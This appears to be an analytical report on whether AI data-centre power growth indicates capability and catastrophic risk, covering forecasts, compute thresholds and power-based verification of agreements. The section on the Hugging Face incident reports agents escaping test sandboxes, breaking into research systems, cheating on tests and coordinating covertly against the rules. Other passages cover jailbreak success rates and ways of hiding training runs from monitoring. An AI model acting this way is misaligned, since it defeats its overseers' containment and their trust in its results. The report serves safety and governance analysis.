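Forecasters can also start with AI developers' demand for compute and calculate how much power it would take. EPRI and Epoch AI did this in a joint paper in August 2025, projecting that the largest frontier training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The largest runs in 2025 needed about 150 MW, so power demand would have to multiply by 1.9 to 2.5 each year, roughly continuing the existing trend.

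According to S&P Global, the same paper put total American AI power at about 5 GW, possibly rising to more than 50 GW by 2030. The 5 GW figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated worldwide AI capacity at 30 GW by the end of 2025, and far more than 5 GW of that was in the United States. The paper's figure was either too low, or it covered a narrower quantity or an earlier date.

Utilities can use these projections to see what to prepare for if the trend in training continues. The projections aren't independent evidence that it will continue, because the researchers calculated the power demand by assuming that compute would grow. The same is true of two well-known forecasts of much more capable AI.

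In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner set out a sequence of training clusters, each with ten times the power and computing capacity of the one before. The table compares this sequence with Epoch AI's figures for single sites.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Largest comparable site built or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW, about 1 million H100-equivalents | New Carlisle, 1.04 GW; Colossus 2, 0.95 GW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
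| 2028 | 10 GW, about 10 million H100-equivalents | Hyperion in January 2028, 1.7 GW and 3.7 million H100-equivalents |
| 2030 | 100 GW, about 100 million H100-equivalents | Too far ahead for construction data |

Aschenbrenner's 2026 forecast was very accurate. His 2028 forecast looks too high for a single site, although construction plans could change before the end of that year. Comparing only power also overstates the shortfall. Hyperion would have 17% of the power he forecast for 2028 but 37% of the computing, because he assumed a constant 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt and newer chips provide more.

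The result also depends on whether a cluster has to be at one site. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts across all its sites in 2027. If it could link most of that capacity for one training run, instead of using it to serve customers, it would reach 10 GW early.

Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He estimated that physical compute and better algorithms would each contribute about a threefold gain a year, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work for longer. He used power to assess whether companies could build the clusters, not to calculate capability. The accurate forecast for 2026 therefore supports his view of construction, but his capability forecast has to be tested separately.

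*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing to rise from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, growing 2.25-fold each year. At that rate, the stock would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, so growth was slightly ahead of the forecast.

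Dean used the computing to estimate how many copies of an AI researcher a leading company could run, and how fast. The number of copies matters a great deal in the scenario because AI systems speed up AI research. But the forecast of when such a researcher would exist relied largely on trends in the time horizon and the forecasters' judgement, so it could be wrong by years even if the scenario's figures for chips and power are correct.

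### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker came closer to a forecast in which a change in power could change the result. They combined their assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute with the steady growth of compute and the time horizon between 2019 and 2025, and derived a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time. The researchers applied this rule to a projection in which OpenAI's compute growth slows. In one case, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks seven years later than if the earlier trend continued.

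Forecasters have worked from compute rather than electricity, but chip-efficiency figures make it possible to start from power. Suppose the time horizon doubles every five months while power grows by a factor of 2.3 a year and computing per watt by 1.4, so that compute grows by about 3.2. If power growth fell to a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI finds among planned record sites, compute would grow by only 2.1. That is 63% as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon would double every eight months.

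A month of work (about 167 hours) is just under six doublings from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching it would take 29 months at the faster rate and 45 at the slower one, so slower power growth would delay month-long tasks by 16 months. The delay would be shorter if Hyperion and other new sites get more computing from each watt, as Epoch AI expects.

The rule depends on its assumptions, and a close fit between two steadily rising series is weak evidence that they are linked. The researchers' model also excludes the possibility that AI systems could speed up their own development without more compute. A forecaster who thinks this is plausible would expect slower growth in power to delay AI progress less, or not at all.

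### How to value an indicator

Forecasting the risk from AI takes more than forecasting its capability. In *Conditional Trees*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of that risk. They define catastrophe very narrowly, as AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

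The researchers measured each question by its value of information. Let U be the catastrophe and c the event that a question asks about. A forecaster gives the probability of c, the probability of U, and the probability of U if c happens. The probability of U if c doesn't happen follows from these three. The value of information is then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

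D measures the difference between a new probability q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

To compare people with different views of the risk, the researchers express this value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

A hypothetical example shows what a high score would require. A forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance that power demand will grow fast. Fast growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 15%, and slow growth would lower it to 5%. D is 0.0122 for fast growth and 0.0167 for slow growth, which average 0.0145. A question that settled whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.325, so the power question scores 4.5% of the maximum.

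If power growth moved the forecaster only to 11% or 9%, the question would have 0.17% of the maximum value. The change in their estimate is a fifth as large, but the value falls to about a twenty-sixth. An indicator that shifts everyone's estimate slightly therefore scores very low, even if everyone agrees that it is relevant.

### What the conditional trees included

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked which events, if they happened by certain dates (usually 2030, 2050 and 2070), would be strong signs of greater risk. They then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, although they never wrote a full set of rules for a few of them.

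Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, and rankings by colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views, to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts each answered a few chosen at random. On average, the experts estimated the probability of the catastrophe at 16.8% and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

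None of the 75 questions is about electricity, though experts did propose several about compute and investment. The experts could name any warning sign they liked, and the researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions. The omission is therefore some evidence that experts didn't regard power as a leading sign of danger, but it is weak because most of the interviews took place before AI's electricity use became a prominent subject.

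| Question | What it asks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PV30 | By the end of 2030, will the largest training run use at least 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, with algorithmic progress close to Ajeya Cotra's forecast? | Not in the main survey |
| XS30 | Will compute for leading models cost more in 2030 than in Cotra's "low progress" forecast? | Not in the main survey |
| LQ30 | By 2030, will the combined speed of the ten fastest listed supercomputers rise more than 100-fold in one year? | Not in the main survey |
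| HV30 | Will many small laboratories build very intelligent systems cheaply, or will investment run into resource limits without matching gains in intelligence? | Never completed |
| VL70 | Will $1 trillion of spending on AI compute coincide with experts finding alignment difficult and politicians paying it little attention? | 10.19% of maximum value for experts, 0.54% for superforecasters |

The researcher Cotra built a widely used model of when there would be enough compute for transformative AI. PV30 comes closest to the link between power and frontier training, since a training run of that size would have needed a very large data centre with the chips of the time. But it covers compute and algorithms together, and there is no careful estimate of its value because it was not shortlisted.

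The second half of HV30 describes a world in which power demand would be a bad indicator of capability. Companies invest heavily in AI and robots until they run short of resources, but intelligence doesn't improve to match. Similarly, in OX35, another uncompleted question, developers use about four times as much compute, yet their benchmark scores aren't heading for human level. Careful forecasts on either question would have helped to show how much people's view of risk depends on the third premise, that more compute yields more capability.

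VL70 has by far the best score of the compute questions, probably because of its condition about dangerous AI rather than its compute threshold. Its detailed rules use the first $1 trillion of spending mainly to set a date. Within three years of that date, most of a panel would have to strongly agree that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is hard and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. Mentions of AI safety in the US Congress would also have to stay well below mentions of Covid in 2021. Experts would worry more on learning that most useful AI systems were dangerous, whether or not the computers had cost a trillion dollars.

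The 10.19% is also an average of only five experts. When the researchers adjusted for how high or low each person's scores tended to be, VL70 was almost exactly average for the experts, which suggests that one or two people produced the high figure. After the same adjustment, VL70 ranked first among all the questions the superforecasters answered. The two groups may have been closer than 10.19% and 0.54% suggest.

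The closest question to a plain growth indicator in the main survey was VL30, about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, will at least double every two years until 2030. It scored 1.68% of the maximum value among superforecasters, the second-highest of their 2030 questions, and 0.64% among experts. But in the quick round, every superforecaster had given it a value of zero. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the same people's quick and careful scores was only 0.03. Their rankings of indicators seem to have depended heavily on how long they thought about them, or on chance.

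One person's answers could also determine a question's rank. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was about AI systems locking large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or other parts of normal life. It averaged 3.55% because one of the eight gave it 25%. That person gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe a hundredfold if it happened. None of the differences between questions in the main survey was statistically significant.

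McCaslin and colleagues report that the concerned experts generally got more information from signs of misaligned AI and from actual harm. They suggest that governments that mostly track capabilities and investment may be giving those signals too much weight as warnings of extinction. Power demand is even less direct evidence, since it is at best a sign of investment and capability. The researchers call their evidence on the experts' views relatively weak and note that nobody knows how accurate such long-range conditional forecasts are.

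### Asking about power directly

LEAP could provide a much larger sample, but it has mostly kept the subjects apart. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, Connacher Murphy, who works on the panel, said that the institute tends to study risk in separate projects with people who know each risk well, and that later waves would include some risk questions.

Two questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus connect AI with energy, but neither tests power demand as an indicator. *In which year will AI infrastructure account for 10% or more* (2025) asks only about AI's share of world electricity. *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and asks about energy use afterwards. In February 2025 it had 19 forecasters, and the upper quartile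 of their forecasts was seven times the lower quartile.

A forecast of energy given AGI can't simply be reversed. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and that energy use would be high in 80% of cases with AGI but also in 60% of cases without it. Observing high energy use would raise the chance of AGI only to 57%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

To learn whether power growth is informative, forecasters would have to predict capability under both fast and slow growth. They could start from the roughly 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and answer these questions:

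1. What is the chance that capacity will exceed 120 GW at the end of 2027, having doubled twice? What is the chance that it will be below 60 GW?
2. What will the best ECI score be at the end of 2028 in each case?
3. What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in each case?
4. How would the answers change if you already knew how many H100-equivalents the world had?

The gap between the two answers to the second question would show how much forecasters think power matters for capability. A gap of 10 ECI points, for example, would correspond to about two doublings of the time horizon. Answers to the third question would provide the figures for a value-of-information score. If most of the gap disappeared in the answers to the fourth question, power would be useful only as a stand-in for chips.

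Forecasters would also need to know why growth in power demand was slow. If officials stopped new grid connections, slow growth could hold back models that developers were otherwise ready to train. If investors had lost confidence because models were no longer improving, slow growth would be a symptom of stalled AI progress. A forecast that covers every possible reason suits someone who only wants an indicator, but a government considering a limit on power needs a forecast for official restrictions alone.

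These answers would still be opinions, but a randomised experiment could test whether power data makes forecasts more accurate. The institute could give half of LEAP's approximately 277 experts the latest capacity estimates from satellite images and permits, give the other half none, and ask everyone to predict the best ECI score a year later. Each group would have nearly 140 people, but they would all be predicting the same number, so one unexpectedly good model could make either group look better by luck. The institute would have to repeat the experiment with different measures and over several years before it could credit the power data with any improvement.

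## From capability to catastrophic risk

Even a perfect forecast of capability would leave the fifth premise open: that more capable models mean more catastrophic risk. A capable model causes a catastrophe only if someone misuses it or it acts harmfully by itself, and nobody stops the result in time. For any one route to catastrophe, a simple product separates these conditions:

risk = capability × access × failure of safeguards × exposure

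Each factor is a probability over some period, given the factors before it.

- Capability: some AI system can do the dangerous task.
- Access: a person who wants to cause harm gets to use that system. For loss of control, the system itself can reach the tools and networks it would need.
- Failure of safeguards: refusals, monitoring and containment don't stop the attempt.
- Exposure: society is vulnerable enough for the attempt to end in catastrophe.

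If the four values are 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the risk is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Raising the probability of the capability from 50% to 100% would double the risk, while raising the failure rate of safeguards from 10% to 50% would multiply it by five. Growth in power directly affects only capability, through compute and better models. Once some system can certainly do the task, more power can't raise that factor further.

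Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a similar chain for training compute, which is one step closer to risk than electricity is. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They add that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, how well institutions cope with attacks, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

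The factors can also affect one another. A developer that finds a model dangerous may restrict access to it, which lowers the second factor as the first rises. But a more capable model may be better at getting round its safeguards.

### Biology and models that need little compute

In biology, the main fear is that AI will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. General-purpose models could give advice, while specialised models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, can be much smaller. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and rely partly on other regulations to address those risks.

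Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, had a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Training a model of that size on H100s takes about 98 MWh, at the efficiency assumed earlier for the 10^27 FLOP run. About 290 chips drawing 410 kW in total could finish it in ten days. Ten thousand of these runs would use as much electricity as the 10^27 FLOP run, so even a sharp rise in the number of dangerous biological models could fail to show up in power figures.

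The low threshold was a precaution and doesn't show that models of that size are dangerous. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and vaccines and hospitals can limit an outbreak. All of these affect the risk without noticeably changing how much electricity AI uses.

### Cyberattacks and the most capable models

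Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that dangerous abilities come with the most capable models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for such abilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new attacks on such targets given only a general goal.

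OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for its next model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the definition, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of attack skills. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens, so a successful attack may now take less computing as well as less skill.

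Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives a general reason to expect this pattern. The best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first. GPT-5 has since weakened that rule by outperforming GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model, but it may not be the largest. Astra is therefore good evidence that greater capability brings danger, but weaker evidence that larger training runs do.

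OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through was almost five times smaller for Astra.

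A persistent attacker would reduce that benefit. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with over 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can restrict accounts that keep trying, but the example shows that the formula's term for safeguard failure can't be taken directly from a refusal rate.

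### Open-weight models and access

Restrictions like Astra's work only while the developer controls the model. After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. Users can also fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

Open-weight models can come close to the frontier within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about four months to come close to OpenAI's first o1 model. OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match its own models' cyber abilities. R1 is a single case and OpenAI's statement is a prediction, so neither establishes how long the delay usually lasts.

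The power needed to copy a capability falls during that delay. If the required training compute fell 13-fold in a year, as one forecaster cited earlier expected, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year later. For a 100-day run on H100s, average IT power would fall from 41 MW to about 3 MW. Access could therefore spread most quickly just as the training runs became hard to detect from power figures. Once a model's weights are public, others can use it without training it again.

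### The Hugging Face incident

Loss of control means that an AI system takes harmful actions that no one intended, and people can't stop or correct it. A limited example occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. Models that the company meant to isolate from the internet escaped their test environments and broke into some research systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

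An unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. It was running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and many of its agents (copies working on separate tasks) were trying to cheat on tests they couldn't pass. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised against the rules.

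Containment greatly affected how serious the incident became. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One internal team had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a security problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. According to OpenAI, retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

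CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. An equally capable model that respected its limits would not have needed such strong barriers. OpenAI later used a simulated environment to test whether models would try to get into off-limits systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

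The more capable model was therefore safer on this measure, contrary to a simple reading of the fifth premise. But the result comes from the developer's own simulation, and observing no attempts doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 tests and seen no attempts, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%.

OpenAI found that the agents most responsible had used an unusually large amount of reasoning, and that sharing discoveries had let them pool their computing. More chips can support more agents working for longer, so power has some bearing on how much harm a group of agents could do. But the chips would have drawn similar amounts of electricity if the agents had spent the same time on their assigned tasks, so power readings alone would not show that the agents had left the test.

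### Safety pauses and electricity use

After the incident, OpenAI slowed its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models a second time.

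The best-known power figures couldn't show either pause, because Epoch AI tracks capacity rather than use, and the IEA and Berkeley Lab estimate only annual consumption. If a fifth of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 had gone idle for two weeks, consumption would have fallen by about 128 GWh, or 0.03% of the IEA's total for all data centres in 2025. The fall would have been smaller if OpenAI had used the chips for other work.

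Detecting a pause would require frequent meter readings from the sites that OpenAI used for the affected training. An observer would also have to know the normal workload there, because a faulty electrical transformer or a week of low customer demand could cause the same dip in power use.

Safety work can raise electricity use. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If the monitored inference used 1,000 MW, and monitoring needed the same power per unit of computing, monitoring would add about 200 MW. The extra power would run a stronger safeguard and would not directly affect capability.

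### Training compute as a legal filter

Legislators have used training compute to decide which developers have extra safety duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

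California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives the law's thresholds as 10^26 FLOP for models and $500 million in yearly revenue for large developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that late amendments brought the New York act closer to California's law. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, both laws mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents.

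In 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. The law's thresholds closely follow those of the other two, but it also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG considered it unclear whether the three laws would be challenged.

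The laws also use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters than forecasters often have in mind. MultiState (2025) summarises California's definition as an incident that injures at least 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. An indicator that predicted such incidents might still be a poor guide to mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, as long as the training method stays the same. Thresholds mostly spare small companies because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. They compare compute thresholds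 to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses 45 million monthly users to identify the largest platforms before requiring them to assess their risks.

They want regulators to test the selected models for dangerous abilities before deciding which safeguards to require. The developer of a harmless model selected by mistake would then face some testing and paperwork, but the model would not be blocked. A dangerous model could still fall below the threshold, so they also want other rules.

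Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. She writes that governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Better data and training methods also let small models beat larger ones. In one of her examples, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

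That example shows that size is a poor guide when methods differ, but parameter count isn't the same as training compute, since a small model trained on enough text can use a lot of compute. BLOOM was also far from the best model of its size, so the comparison doesn't show that small models acquire new dangerous abilities before frontier models do. Heim and Koessler accept some of Hooker's concerns, but reply that she overlooks the difference between a first filter and a final judgement of risk.

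Hooker's objection about compute used after training has become more important. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a threshold can match one above it by using more compute for each answer, though an old model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more inference. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. That advice fits less well now that developers use far more reinforcement learning. However, the EU's count includes training after the first stage.

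The significance of a fixed threshold also changes over time. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. That is a reason to lower the threshold. But each year more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if regulators only want to examine the most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them with more than 10^26.

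The EU already faces this choice. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, similarly thought its fixed 10^26 threshold could capture routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities.

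Hooker suggests a threshold that moves with each year's models, combined with a risk index based on several measures. Electricity use would be a worse filter than training compute, because a data centre's total combines the electricity used for many models and doesn't show which one needs testing.

### How much a power surprise should change a forecast

A forecaster can still treat unexpected growth in power as evidence about risk. Suppose they give a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by some date, and AI data centres then gain power much faster than expected. They judge this surprise to be 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by this likelihood ratio:

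prior odds = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

new odds = 0.0526 × 1.5 = 0.0789

new probability = 0.0789 / 1.0789 = 7.3%

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the ratio.

| Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 1.2 | 5.9% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 13.6% |

The ratio is a judgement because no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can count how often rapid power growth came before one. It could even be below 1 if faster growth mostly reflected spending on safety.

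One way to make this judgement more rigorous is to estimate separately how power demand relates to capability growth and how capability growth relates to catastrophe. Suppose a power surprise has a 40% chance when capability is growing fast and a 20% chance when it isn't. Suppose also that capability grows fast in 80% of cases that end in catastrophe and 50% of those that don't. If power demand gives no further information about risk once capability growth is known, the chance of a surprise is 36% in cases that end in catastrophe (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 30% in those that don't. A surprise is then only 1.2 times as likely in the catastrophic cases, even though fast capability growth doubles the chance of one. Observing a surprise would raise a 5% estimate of catastrophe to 5.9%.

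Better data could reduce the uncertainty in parts of this calculation. Researchers could use delays at individual data centres to help estimate the link between power and capability. They could also record near misses and successful attacks at each developer, then check whether these became more common after unexpected growth in computing, allowing for the number of users and changes in reporting. They would have to rely on opinions for the final step to catastrophe, such as the conditional forecasts in *Conditional Trees*.

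The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A permit, a satellite image and a company announcement may all concern one new site. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 once for each of two of these sources would raise the estimate to 10.6%, although the second might add almost nothing. This multiplier should also be close to 1 for someone who already knows how capable the new models are, unless power demand adds information, such as how many copies a developer can run.

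### Using power to check an agreement

Power demand could be more useful for checking whether countries keep an agreement to limit AI training than for assessing catastrophic risk. Inspectors would need to know where large-scale computing happens and what it is used for, but they wouldn't need to predict how likely a catastrophe is.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored data centres, making sure new chips go only to those data centres, and finding hidden ones. It compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include power monitoring as a way to find hidden data centres.

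*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains why large data centres are hard to hide. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, so it needs large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, both of which satellites can detect. Governments may also be more willing to share electricity data than other intelligence, and an unusually large load can give inspectors a reason to visit.

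Satellite detection becomes much less reliable below about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Smaller sites can use ordinary air-conditioning instead of distinctive cooling towers, and a site with about 100 H100-equivalents can fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

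This limit matters because many legal and proposed thresholds are low. The table gives the average IT power needed to reach several of them in 100 days on H100s, under the same assumptions as before.

| Training compute | Where it appears | Average IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 0.4 MW |
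| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act threshold | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's threshold | 41 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed | 410 MW |

A dedicated site for a run at the EU threshold could therefore be too small for satellites to identify reliably. A site for a run at California's threshold would be easier to find, but a developer could divide the work among ten sites using about 4 MW each. Newer chips would lower all the figures. A run could also take place inside a much larger data centre that does ordinary work.

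Electricity records have a similar problem. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but the load could come from a factory, a hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data centre. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Sites with their own generators may not appear in utility records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and notes that some naval reactors can produce more, so a government might be able to power a fairly large site in secret.

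Deliberate concealment makes the limits of this indicator harder to know. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They estimate from production figures that around a million AI chips may have no traceable owner. If these were all H100s, they would need about 1.4 GW of IT power. That much power use would be very hard to hide at one site, but much easier to hide across 280 sites of 5 MW each.

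Other evidence can fill some of these gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes infrared imaging, inspections, records from equipment suppliers and protection for whistleblowers. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. A whistleblower could reveal a project even if its computing was spread over many small sites.

At a known data centre, inspectors may want to distinguish training from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load from hour to hour, while inference varies with customers' requests. Many factories also draw power steadily, so hourly readings provide only a rough clue.

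More frequent power readings can reveal when a data centre is training a model. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle as its speed drifts. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples that contained no large training run.

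At a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day if inspectors treated each of the day's 288 five-minute samples separately. Kimpson et al. therefore also combined a full day's readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They still caught at least 87% of runs when the operator used the most effective disguise they tested.

These results come from simulated power data, and the researchers chose the inference settings themselves. A real data centre may produce patterns that the simulation lacks. The method looks for a regular cycle, so other machines with a similar cycle can trigger it, and training that doesn't synchronise its chips may go undetected. Inspectors would need to compare the readings with other records before accusing anyone of breaking an agreement.

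If officials still couldn't establish what a site was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have them shut it down as a last resort. Officials could cut the electricity to all its chips from a single point, but only if they had already found the site.
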